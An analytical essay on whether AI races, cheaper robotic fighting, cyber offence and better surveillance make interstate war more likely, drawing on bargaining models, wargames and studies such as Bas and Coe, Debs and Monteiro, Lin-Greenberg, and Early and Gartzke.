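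The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had an atomic bomb, although senior officials seriously considered it. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote himself a note about dropping one on Stalin. Historians usually explain the decision by the cost of such a war, since the United States had sent most of its army home and had few bombs, or by moral objections to an unprovoked attack. Bas and Coe reply that the United States could have rearmed, as it did in only two years after 1950. They suggest that American leaders felt no urgency because their intelligence agencies expected a Soviet test by 1953, with only a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. The Soviet Union, which had spies in the American programme and hid its own programme, tested a bomb in August 1949.

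The early test fits the idea of a lucky rival, but it doesn't prove that Washington would have attacked if it had known when the test would happen. Bas and Coe acknowledge that they cannot use their model to choose between this explanation and the older ones. A government that thought the losses from war would be too great would also have put off preparing for it.

The most disputed case is the Six-Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, which began before either side had a nuclear weapon it could deliver. Some historians cited by Bas and Coe argue that Israel saw Egyptian troop movements into the Sinai as the prelude to an attack on its nuclear programme. But Egypt had also closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and expelled United Nations peacekeepers, which would have alarmed Israel even without a reactor. The nuclear programme may have made the crisis worse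 without being its main cause.

### Why hidden programmes are dangerous

Bas and Coe assume that a state cannot choose whether to acquire the new technology, but *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a state that can. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when the state's rival can see every investment, because the state knows that a large military programme would provoke a preventive war and so never starts one. If the state can hide the programme, it may hope to present the new weapon as a fait accompli. Its rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

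Suppose B believes there is a one-in-four chance that A is secretly building a weapon. The weapon would leave B worse off by 0.6, while an attack to stop it would leave B worse off by 0.1. B's expected loss from waiting is 0.15, so it attacks, even though there is a three-in-four chance that no weapon exists. Debs and Monteiro have also discussed the causes of the Iraq War alongside their article. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons of mass destruction, but found no active programme.

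Secrecy protects a state that is acquiring a weapon in Bas and Coe's model, but it can get the state attacked in Debs and Monteiro's. The results differ because the rival in Bas and Coe's model already knows about the programme and is uncertain only about its progress, whereas the rival in Debs and Monteiro's is unsure whether there is a programme at all. Openness prevents war in Debs and Monteiro's model because the state can still decide not to start a programme.

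AI resembles the first situation more closely. China and the United States each know that the other is developing advanced AI, and neither is likely to stop, because the same systems earn money and have many civilian uses. According to *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, and economic growth rarely causes them. AI could blur this distinction. A government's threat of war over a company's new data centre would be much less credible than the familiar threat of war over a rival's military programme.

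### The race for far more capable AI

The fear that a lead in AI could be decisive rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. A country slightly ahead at the start might soon have superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, while its rival was still months behind. In the two-period example, A's chance of winning would rise from 0.3 to nearly 1, and nothing A could offer beforehand would satisfy B.

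In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country that races may lose to its rival, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody can control. These dangers are connected because a government that fears losing has a reason to cut safety work, and its haste may frighten the other side into attacking or cutting corners too. Some American writers argue that a lead would give the United States time to slow down and make its systems safe. Rendall and his co-authors object that this plan assumes China would let the lead grow without starting a preventive war.

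They also give reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so leaders may dismiss the danger as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that a government might do so again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories.

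Taiwan makes the problem worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which AI depends on. China claims the island, and the United States sells it weapons. Any settlement that gave one power more control over the chips would also make that power stronger later, so the other would have good reason to fear further demands.

Games provide some evidence of how people might respond. In Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and technology companies in an AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players who think their governments are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say that this concern has grown over time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants had to recommend an American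 response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which the US government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

These results show that informed people can see an attack as a sensible response to falling behind. We can't infer from them how often real leaders would attack, partly because a game about a race encourages players to treat AI development as a race. The RAND finding is more useful because it links aggression to a belief that may be false.

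### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this fear could keep the peace. They forecast, in Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will stop that rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or physical strikes on its computers and power supply. If each side expects this, neither should try to race ahead.

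Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examine the proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction". The name refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. A nuclear power usually threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under this proposal a state would threaten to attack because its rival was making progress in AI. If deterrence failed, the state would have to attack preventively or show that it had been bluffing.

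Debs and Monteiro's model gives the proposal some support, because in it the threat of preventive war keeps the peace, but only when each side can see the other's investment. Both sides would also have to know which activities would trigger an attack, and each would have to believe that the other could stop its programme. Without agreement on the trigger, the threat could cause the war it was meant to prevent, because one government might see a new AI model as an attempt to take over the world when the other considered it ordinary.

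A dispersed programme would also be hard to stop. Suppose a state could continue its work from any one of five sites, and an attack on each site had an independent 80 per cent chance of success. All five attacks would succeed only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the attacker would have started a war and its feared rival could still continue the programme. Even destroying every site might only delay the programme if the developers had kept copies of their models and the people who understood them had survived.

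In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Covert sabotage is more tempting than bombing because it may go unpunished. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller analyses how to avert attacks on AGI projects and covers the difficulty of identifying who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. A victim that could not identify the attacker would struggle to deter the next attack and might blame the wrong country.

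RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026) uses game theory to model competition between China and the United States. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each prefers sabotage whatever the other chooses. The author then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and weapons that AGI might make possible, and each addition makes the competition less stable. Sabotage actually happens in this model, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat alone will be enough. Like all such results, these depend on the values the author assigned to each outcome.

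### Why a lead may not be worth a war

The strongest reply to the fear of a decisive lead is that AGI would not automatically give a country power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country with AGI would gain wealth or military strength only by applying it to specific tasks, at a cost that compared well with other ways of doing them. This could take years and sometimes fail. In the two-period example, A's chance of winning might then rise to only 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the two sides could agree on a deal. Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead could achieve because, as Fearon argues, even a far richer and better-armed state could not safely invade a country able to retaliate with them.

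The lead might also disappear quickly. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect spies to copy any breakthrough. Copying reassures the country that is behind, which no longer has to fear permanent weakness. In Bas and Coe's model, however, it can make the leader more dangerous, because a leader that expects to lose its advantage soon has a reason to use it now rather than wait. In the Musket Wars the attackers were the tribes with the new weapons, although most writers on an AI race worry about the country that is falling behind.

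Uncertainty about when a rival will reach AGI may make a preventive attack harder to time. CNAS warns that AGI might not emerge at a single moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. *Peaceful Uncertainty* offers some theoretical support for the view that uncertainty can reduce the risk of war. In its model, states do not know how power will shift and estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in models where states foresee the shift exactly. This finding would be less reassuring if a government treated every new data centre as a possible threshold for AGI, as in Debs and Monteiro's case of a strike without conclusive evidence.

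It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and his co-authors see little public sign that Beijing is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they suspect that American technology companies have reasons to exaggerate the threat. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed the sale of some advanced chips to China. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. It nevertheless recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That would be prudent planning for a grave possibility, but if Chinese officials learned of it, they could reasonably decide to hide their progress or disperse their data centres.

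Perceptions matter because the benefits of winning are mostly conjecture. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND models a state's decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks, such as misuse or loss of control. A government that exaggerated the benefit and ignored the risks would race even if both sides would be safer going slowly.

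RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a rival's lead less frightening. Under the plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that it could withstand a rival's temporary advantage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also calls for resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance. In the two-period example, B would have no reason to attack now if it could still win half the time against a stronger A. But superintelligence does not exist, so nobody can say what a country would need to withstand it.

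### Kreps's case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps bases her call for a faster, more visible race on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. When neither can tell defence from preparation for attack, each assumes the worst and arms in response. Kreps points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She fears that a slow approach to AGI would mean a similar period, with secret and unreliable systems that outsiders could not assess.

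Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders understand each other. A government could use it to estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what damage sanctions would do at home. If several countries ran such simulations under shared rules, they might agree on the probable consequences of a move, which would reduce mutual optimism even if they still disagreed about whose cause was just. But Kreps acknowledges that leaders could trust a shared simulation too much and all make the same mistake.

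She assumes only that governments and rival companies can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, not that companies publish their models. They could track computing power and energy use without inspecting the software. She accepts that a country that revealed more than its rival might put itself at a disadvantage, so she proposes building openness in small steps that others can check.

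Bas and Coe's model suggests that openness will be easiest when it is least needed. A state whose programme is advancing slowly can calm its rival by proving this, while a state close to success has strong reason to hide its progress, because its rival then has most to gain from attacking. Kreps's combination of speed and visibility would therefore help to prevent wars over programmes that do not exist or pose little danger. But if one country were about to gain a decisive lead, visibility would show its rival when to strike, and speed would leave the two governments little time to negotiate. This objection is weaker if, as Kreps expects, full AGI takes another 15 to 30 years. Brundage's forecast of 2027 would leave the governments almost none of that time.

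## Whether cheaper fighting and easier attack make war more likely

A government can make fighting cheaper and less dangerous for its own forces without AGI. Drones already do work that once put pilots in danger, and AI is reducing the number of people needed to operate them.

In the earlier bargaining example, cutting each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.02 shrank the range of acceptable settlements from 0.4–0.6 to 0.48–0.52. Both sides still prefer an even split to war, so two governments that agree about their strength have no more reason to fight than before, but they have much less room for error.

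Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.55, while B correctly puts A's chance at 0.50. If war costs each side 0.1, A demands at least 0.45, so it would still accept an even split. If war costs each side 0.02, A demands at least 0.53 but B will concede no more than 0.52, so the same error rules out every deal. Overconfidence as large as the average among the officials Friedman studied would also rule out every deal at this lower cost.

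Cheaper fighting can also lead a government to risk war without making a mistake. Suppose A can make B only one offer to divide a prize worth 1, and knows that B's chance of winning a war is either 0.55 or 0.45, with equal probability. If war costs each side 0.1, A can guarantee peace by offering B 0.45, which leaves A with 0.55. If A offered 0.35, B would accept only if its chance of winning was 0.45. A would keep 0.65 if B accepted and get 0.35 if B fought, an average of 0.5, so A makes the higher offer. If war costs each side 0.02, guaranteeing peace leaves A with only 0.47, while the lower offer, now 0.43, still gives A an average of 0.5. A therefore makes the lower offer, and war follows half the time.

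If only A has the machines, its demands rise as well. Suppose A holds 0.45 of the prize today. If fighting would cost it 0.1, A expects 0.4 from war and leaves things as they are. If the cost falls to 0.02, A expects 0.48 and has a reason to threaten war unless B gives up more. B would do better to concede, but it first has to recognise that A's threat, which would have been a bluff a few years ago, is now real.

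### Robots and a war over a third country

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, uses game theory to study a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an aggressor's chance of success (a higher p in the bargaining model), reducing the economic cost of war (a lower cA) and increasing the political benefit of fighting (a larger private gain for A's leader). None of these effects is certain, and each would only slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force.

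Two states that both see a shift in strength can agree on a new settlement, so a better chance of success matters more when the aggressor also has to guess whether the target's protector will fight. Suppose the aggressor would gain 1 if the United States stayed out and lose 1 if it intervened. The aggressor would attack if it put the chance of intervention below 50 per cent. If robots made it easier for the United States to send forces, and the aggressor's estimate rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the robots would have prevented a war. The dissertation therefore recommends that the United States use new technology to improve its prospects of winning and to make mobilisation cheaper, which would make its commitments more credible. It recommends giving less weight to reducing the economic cost of fighting.

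The author also examined whether using robots would make a war more popular. In the scenario tested, using robots had no statistically significant effect on Russian public support for military intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence. This is evidence against the common assumption that people will readily support a war if their own soldiers stay safe. The evidence is limited because a non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect, and people might respond differently to another war or in another country.

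### What armed drones have changed

However, research reviewed in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) finds that US presidents, national security officials and the public are all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a person may prefer drones for a mission without becoming more supportive of the war it is part of.

The philosopher George Lucas (2024) argues in *From Future War to Future Peace* that nobody can name a war that was fought because remotely piloted aircraft or precision weapons existed. In his view, wars have political and economic causes, and technology affects how destructive they are and who wins. He cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Hamas attack of October 2023 as conflicts that new technology did not make easier to start.

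His challenge is a useful check on confident claims, but a real effect could easily fail to meet it. If drones raised the chance of war in a typical crisis from 10 to 12 per cent, one war in six would not have happened without them, and nobody could say which one. Lucas also counts wars, whereas governments have used drones mostly for smaller operations. The United States carried out strikes in Pakistan for years without officially acknowledging a war there. He concedes that low casualties, combined with a volunteer army, have insulated the American public from the consequences of its leaders' policies.

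In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann distinguished between these uses. They argued that drones matter a good deal for counterterrorism and for authoritarian governments that want to control their own people. They expected little effect on wars between states, because an air force or modern air defences could easily shoot down the slow drones of that time. They also thought that drones could help rivals monitor disputed territory, and that unclear policies on how to respond to a lost drone could lead to misunderstandings. Their technical judgement about wars between states is now out of date, since both armies in Ukraine use cheap drones in enormous numbers. Their broader point, that the effect depends on who uses the drone and against whom, still seems right.

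Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, studies how states respond to losing a drone. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The price of the aircraft does not seem to explain such differences. When Iran shot down a $130 million American naval drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

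Real incidents differ in many ways, so Lin-Greenberg ran wargames that differed only in whether the aircraft shot down had a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. The aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, with all four people aboard killed.

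All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. As one player put it, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The teams that lost drones worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

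The games could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of its crew's deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore also gave 158 American officers a similar scenario, varying whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. All the players and respondents were American, and officers advise on such decisions more often than they make them, so the results may not hold for a Chinese general or an elected leader under public pressure.

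Restraint after a loss may also encourage the other side to shoot, and Lin-Greenberg reports that a further wargame showed this effect. The Chinese players in RAND's wargame seem to have reasoned this way about unmanned aircraft, but they were wrong. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that in 2025 NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace, but that when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to bring them down.

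Drones therefore seem to make small uses of force more common but each incident less dangerous, so their effect on the overall risk of war depends on which change is larger. If a state flew ten times as many missions with drones as it would have flown with crews, and lost the same share of them, the total risk would fall only if each loss were less than a tenth as likely to start a war. No experiment has measured either change. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg himself denies that drones prevent war and warns that leaders who see them as cheap may enter more confrontations.

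### What robots can settle

In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) argues that cheaper fighting will make conflict more frequent but less decisive. He builds his account of automated war on the point that a lost drone provokes little anger because its owner has lost little. For the same reason, the loss reveals little about how much the owner is prepared to suffer.

Fighting gives governments evidence about who is stronger and who cares more about the prize. A battle between two robot armies would show which side had the better robots. But it would not show how much each side cared unless the robots were expensive compared with the prize, and the purpose of using robots is to keep losses down. The defeated side could reject "trial by robot combat", build more robots and try again.

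Some officers seem to understand the problem. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes a scenario in which Lin-Greenberg's players could choose between a crewed B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked to send both.

Gartzke expects a side that cannot win against machines to look for people to attack. Destroying a rich country's drones may only lead it to send more, while killing its citizens might persuade it to leave. He gives the example of Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 American soldiers led President Clinton to withdraw. If no soldiers are on the battlefield, the remaining targets are leaders, supply workers, allies and civilians at home. The winner of a robot war could also be tempted to attack people. In 1991,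 weeks of bombing did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait, and ground forces had to drive his army out.

By contrast, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than conventional war does, and still predicts instability. The paper calls this assumption optimistic, and Gartzke's reasoning explains why the assumption might be wrong even if every weapon worked as designed.

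If Gartzke is right, war with robots only appears to reduce losses. Suppose each side loses 0.02 when the war stays between machines, but one such war in four spreads to cities and each side loses 0.4. Each side then loses 0.115 on average, slightly more than the 0.1 it lost in the old kind of war. Leaders who foresaw this would have at least as much reason to settle as before, but leaders who counted only the machines would think that the bargaining range had almost disappeared.

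Gartzke is reasoning about wars without human combatants, which he acknowledges have never happened. In Ukraine, drones mostly attack soldiers and their vehicles, and both armies have suffered enormous casualties. Between armies of similar strength, machines have so far done more to endanger soldiers than to replace them.

### Whether easy attack causes war

Machines may also change what political scientists call the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Robert Jervis made the idea central to the study of war in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). One of his tests was whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack it. If it can spend less, both states can be safe at once, but if it must spend more, each can become safe only by threatening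 the other. He thought the danger was greatest when attack had this advantage and nobody could tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Drones and software often can't be classed as one or the other.

Fearon's 1995 article used the bargaining model to derive a more exact condition. A peaceful settlement exists only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the total cost of war to both sides. Suppose two sides are equally strong and whichever attacks first has a 0.55 chance of winning, so the advantage of striking first is 0.55 minus 0.45, or 0.1. If war costs each side 0.1, each expects 0.45 from striking first, and any division that gives each side at least 0.45 keeps the peace. If war costs each side only 0.02, each expects 0.53, and no division can give both that much. Cheap fighting and easy attack are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone.

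Stephen Van Evera, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, because aggressors see more opportunities, frightened states expand to protect themselves, and every state has more reason to strike first. He also thought conquest has seldom been easy in modern times, but that leaders have often believed it was, and that this mistaken belief can be as dangerous as a real offensive advantage. In 1914, for example, European armies planned to attack even though machine guns and trenches favoured the defender.

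Statistical tests of whether easier attack makes war more likely have produced conflicting results. Karen Ruth Adams, in *Attack and Conquer?* (2003), classified periods since 1800 by whether the technology of the time favoured attack, defence or nuclear deterrence. She found that great powers attacked and conquered one another more often when technology favoured attack. Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney, in *Offense-Defense Theory* (2005), found little evidence that the balance between attack and defence explains wars and militarised disputes.

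Neither result is conclusive, because both depend on how researchers classify each period. Jack Levy showed in 1984 that historians often disagree about which side the technology of an era favoured. A researcher who knows how Hitler's campaigns of 1940 turned out will find it hard to judge independently whether tanks favoured the attacker. Great-power wars are also rare, so a test may depend heavily on a few of them. Stephen Biddle argues that the same weapons produce very different results depending on how well troops use cover, dispersal and combined arms. If he is right, the balance between attack and defence depends more on which two armies are fighting than on the era.

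Keir Lieber's *War and the Engineers* (2005) examines what leaders believed when railways, modern artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons were new. Lieber found little sign that beliefs about the offense-defense balance drove their decisions to go to war, and he disputed the view that German leaders in 1914 expected an easy victory. His cases are a serious problem for the strong version of the theory, but they do not refute the bargaining model's narrower condition, which concerns the advantage of striking first in a particular crisis.

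### AI and the balance in cyberspace

The balance between offense and defense is especially hard to measure in cyber operations. On land, an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender, according to a rough military rule. Many officials believe the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single balance can be defined, because people use the term for the cost of an operation, the damage it does, the influence it gives or the inconvenience of guarding against it. Estimates of an attack's cost differ by up to a factor of a million.

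Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber operations favour attackers and nine that they favour defenders, and considered how AI would affect each. For example, an attacker needs only one way in and can choose when to strike, while a defender can watch its own network and rebuild it. He concluded that there is no general answer, because AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others.

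AI has made cyberattacks easier for novices. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* after comparing AI agents with humans in offensive operations. CNAS (2025) expects AI to help skilled attackers too, because states now have to plan major cyber operations well in advance and don't have enough people to carry them out. In *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the Irregular Warfare Initiative also expects attackers to gain in the short term, but it expects defenders to gain in the long term.

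In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain how such a reversal could happen. They argue that when both sides invest more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later. For example, a small army can march around the few troops guarding a long border, but once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, even a large army has to break through prepared positions.

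The same can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently with equally good tools, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds before anyone can exploit it. The attacker succeeds if it finds any flaw the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
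| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. If both sides use the same AI model and find the same flaws, the defender does even better. In practice, though, defenders are often slow to fix flaws, and some pumps, generators and medical devices run for decades on software that nobody updates. During a long transition, attackers could find flaws in such equipment much faster than its owners fix them.

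Even a large advantage for attackers in cyberspace might have little effect on the risk of war. Lohn notes that cyberattacks played a limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that many specialists consider the effects of such attacks small and reversible. Some see them as a "pressure release valve" that lets rivals hurt each other without armed force. The danger would be much greater if an attacker could disable an enemy's warning systems or command network at the start of a war, because that would increase the reward for striking first.

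### Large numbers of cheap machines

In January 2026, RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a broader assessment of how AI may change fighting. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examined quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They call the assessment preliminary, and it deals more with how to win wars than with what starts them.

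ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports that they are fairly optimistic about cyber operations because AI could help programmers write software with fewer flaws. In the example above, cutting the flaws from ten to two would reduce the attacker's best chance from 94 to 44 per cent. However, an attacker that took control of the defender's own AI security software might gain access to the whole network.

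They claim that large numbers of cheap machines can defeat a smaller number of better ones. They use Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. Suppose 300 advanced jets, each nine times as effective as a drone, meet 950 drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, losing about 650 and keeping about 300. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20 jet would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, according to ScienceBlog. At those prices, 950 drones would cost only about as much as 200 J-20s.

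The result depends on the drones arriving together. If they came in three equal waves, the same equations predict that the jets would defeat all three and have about 240 left. An attacker can choose the moment and gather its machines beforehand, while a defender fighting near its own bases can use drones with a shorter range and send them up again sooner. The model does not show which side's advantages matter more, so it does not establish that large numbers of cheap drones favour the attacker. It does suggest that a state could lose hundreds of aircraft without losing a pilot, so fewer of its people would die if it started a war.

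Heitzenrater and colleagues also expect AI to help forces hide, by coordinating decoys, sending false radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. This would protect a defender's missiles from a surprise attack, but it could also conceal preparations for one. They expect command to change little, with headquarters still setting the objectives and leaving local units to decide how to achieve them, because each knows things the other does not.

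In their view, the advantage may go to the side that reorganises its forces best around AI, even if the other side has better algorithms. That would be another source of mutual optimism, because two governments with similar machines could each believe that their own army uses them better.

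## How better surveillance can prevent war or provoke it

Governments can correct some mistaken beliefs about military strength by watching each other's forces. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States, and Soviet leaders encouraged the fear by boasting. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites gave both superpowers unprecedented information about each other and ended the lack of intelligence of the early Cold War.

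A photograph of a missile site gives both sides information that only one side had before. It also makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. In the example based on Schelling's model, leaders would attack if they thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 50 per cent. If satellites reduce both the attacker's gain from a surprise attack and the victim's loss from 0.5 to 0.2, that threshold rises to 80 per cent.

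### The satellite study

In *Spying from Space* (2021), Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested whether reconnaissance satellites have reduced conflict. They note that satellites, unlike most espionage, keep working after everyone knows about them. Other methods usually stop working once the target discovers them, so a state that has learned a secret may be tempted to use it in an attack instead of revealing it. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they argue that when everyone can see an advantage and nobody can easily undo it, the weaker side usually makes concessions instead of fighting.

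They examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and recorded which states had reconnaissance satellites and which pairs had a militarised dispute with high casualties. Serious disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. The result held after they accounted for military and economic power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

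Neither the study's abstract nor the Lowy summary gives the size of the effect. Chance alone would seldom produce a statistically significant result, but the effect may still be small. Satellites would matter much less if they cut serious disputes from 10 to 9 a year for every 10,000 pairs of states than if they cut them from 10 to 3.

*The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (2021) notes that for decades surveillance satellites were expensive and only a handful of nations owned them.

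The first three states with spy satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, already had nuclear weapons when they got them, so other states had a separate reason not to attack them. Statistical controls can only partly solve this problem, because there were few similar states without satellites to compare them with. Comparing one state before and after its first satellite would help, but other things changed too. For example, the Soviet Union launched its first successful reconnaissance satellite in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which both superpowers behaved more carefully.

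Early and Gartzke found that states with satellites started fewer serious disputes, though they should have started more if satellites mainly helped states to attack. They suggest that satellite owners get what they want through diplomacy. If so, some of the measured peace may come from weaker states giving way.

### What photographs leave out

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows the limits of surveillance. Early and Gartzke acknowledge in an article for 360info that satellites left President Putin no chance of strategic surprise and that he invaded anyway. He used the visible build-up to press demands on NATO. Many observers thought he was bluffing, although the United States and Britain predicted the attack in some detail.

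Analysts could count the tanks around Ukraine from satellite images, but the images could not show whether Putin would attack or how hard Ukrainians would fight. Putin seems to have badly misjudged Ukrainian resistance. The images were more useful once the war had begun, when they helped Ukrainian units find and destroy Russian columns. This raised Ukraine's chance of winning, but Putin apparently gave it too little weight before he invaded.

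A government can also see preparations for an attack and misread them. In the autumn of 1973 Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian forces gather along the Suez Canal and concluded that they were holding an exercise. Israel had gone on alert that May, at considerable cost, for an attack that never came. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. More photographs would not have helped much, because the analysts had misjudged what Egypt intended.

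### Sorting images and checking agreements

AI could help most where governments already collect more data than people can examine. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American satellites, aircraft and intercepts probably produce more data than analysts can digest. Software can compare thousands of images of a railway yard and alert an analyst when tank transporters appear. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that Ukraine has used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, and that this helped Ukrainian forces strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson. This is evidence that such tools can find an army in wartime, but it does not show that they can prevent a war.

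Checking arms agreements is a more promising peaceful use of surveillance. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms in 1972, each agreed not to interfere with the satellites the other used to verify them, and not to deliberately hide its forces from those satellites. Verification eases a commitment problem because each side can respond to cheating before it has gone far.

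Suppose a state that secretly breaks an agreement gains 0.3 if it finishes before its rival notices, but loses 0.2 if the rival catches it early. The state gains on average from cheating as long as the chance of early detection is below 60 per cent. If AI raised that chance from 50 to 80 per cent, an expected gain of 0.05 would become an expected loss of 0.1, and the state would do better to keep the agreement.

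False accusations could undo some of this benefit. A program that examined 100,000 images a year and wrongly reported a violation in one of every thousand would produce 100 false reports a year. If officials published them without checking, the agreement might not last long. Satellites also cannot detect some violations. They can count missile launchers but not the warheads inside a missile, which is why inspectors under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia examined missiles in person. AI research is even harder to observe. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could help a state discover its rivals' secrets while hiding its own advances inside a small data centre.

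### Why war forecasts are hard to use

Researchers have built several systems that forecast conflict. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run one called VIEWS, which forecasts every month how many people will die in fighting in each country, up to three years ahead. Its developers compare the forecasts with the deaths researchers later record.

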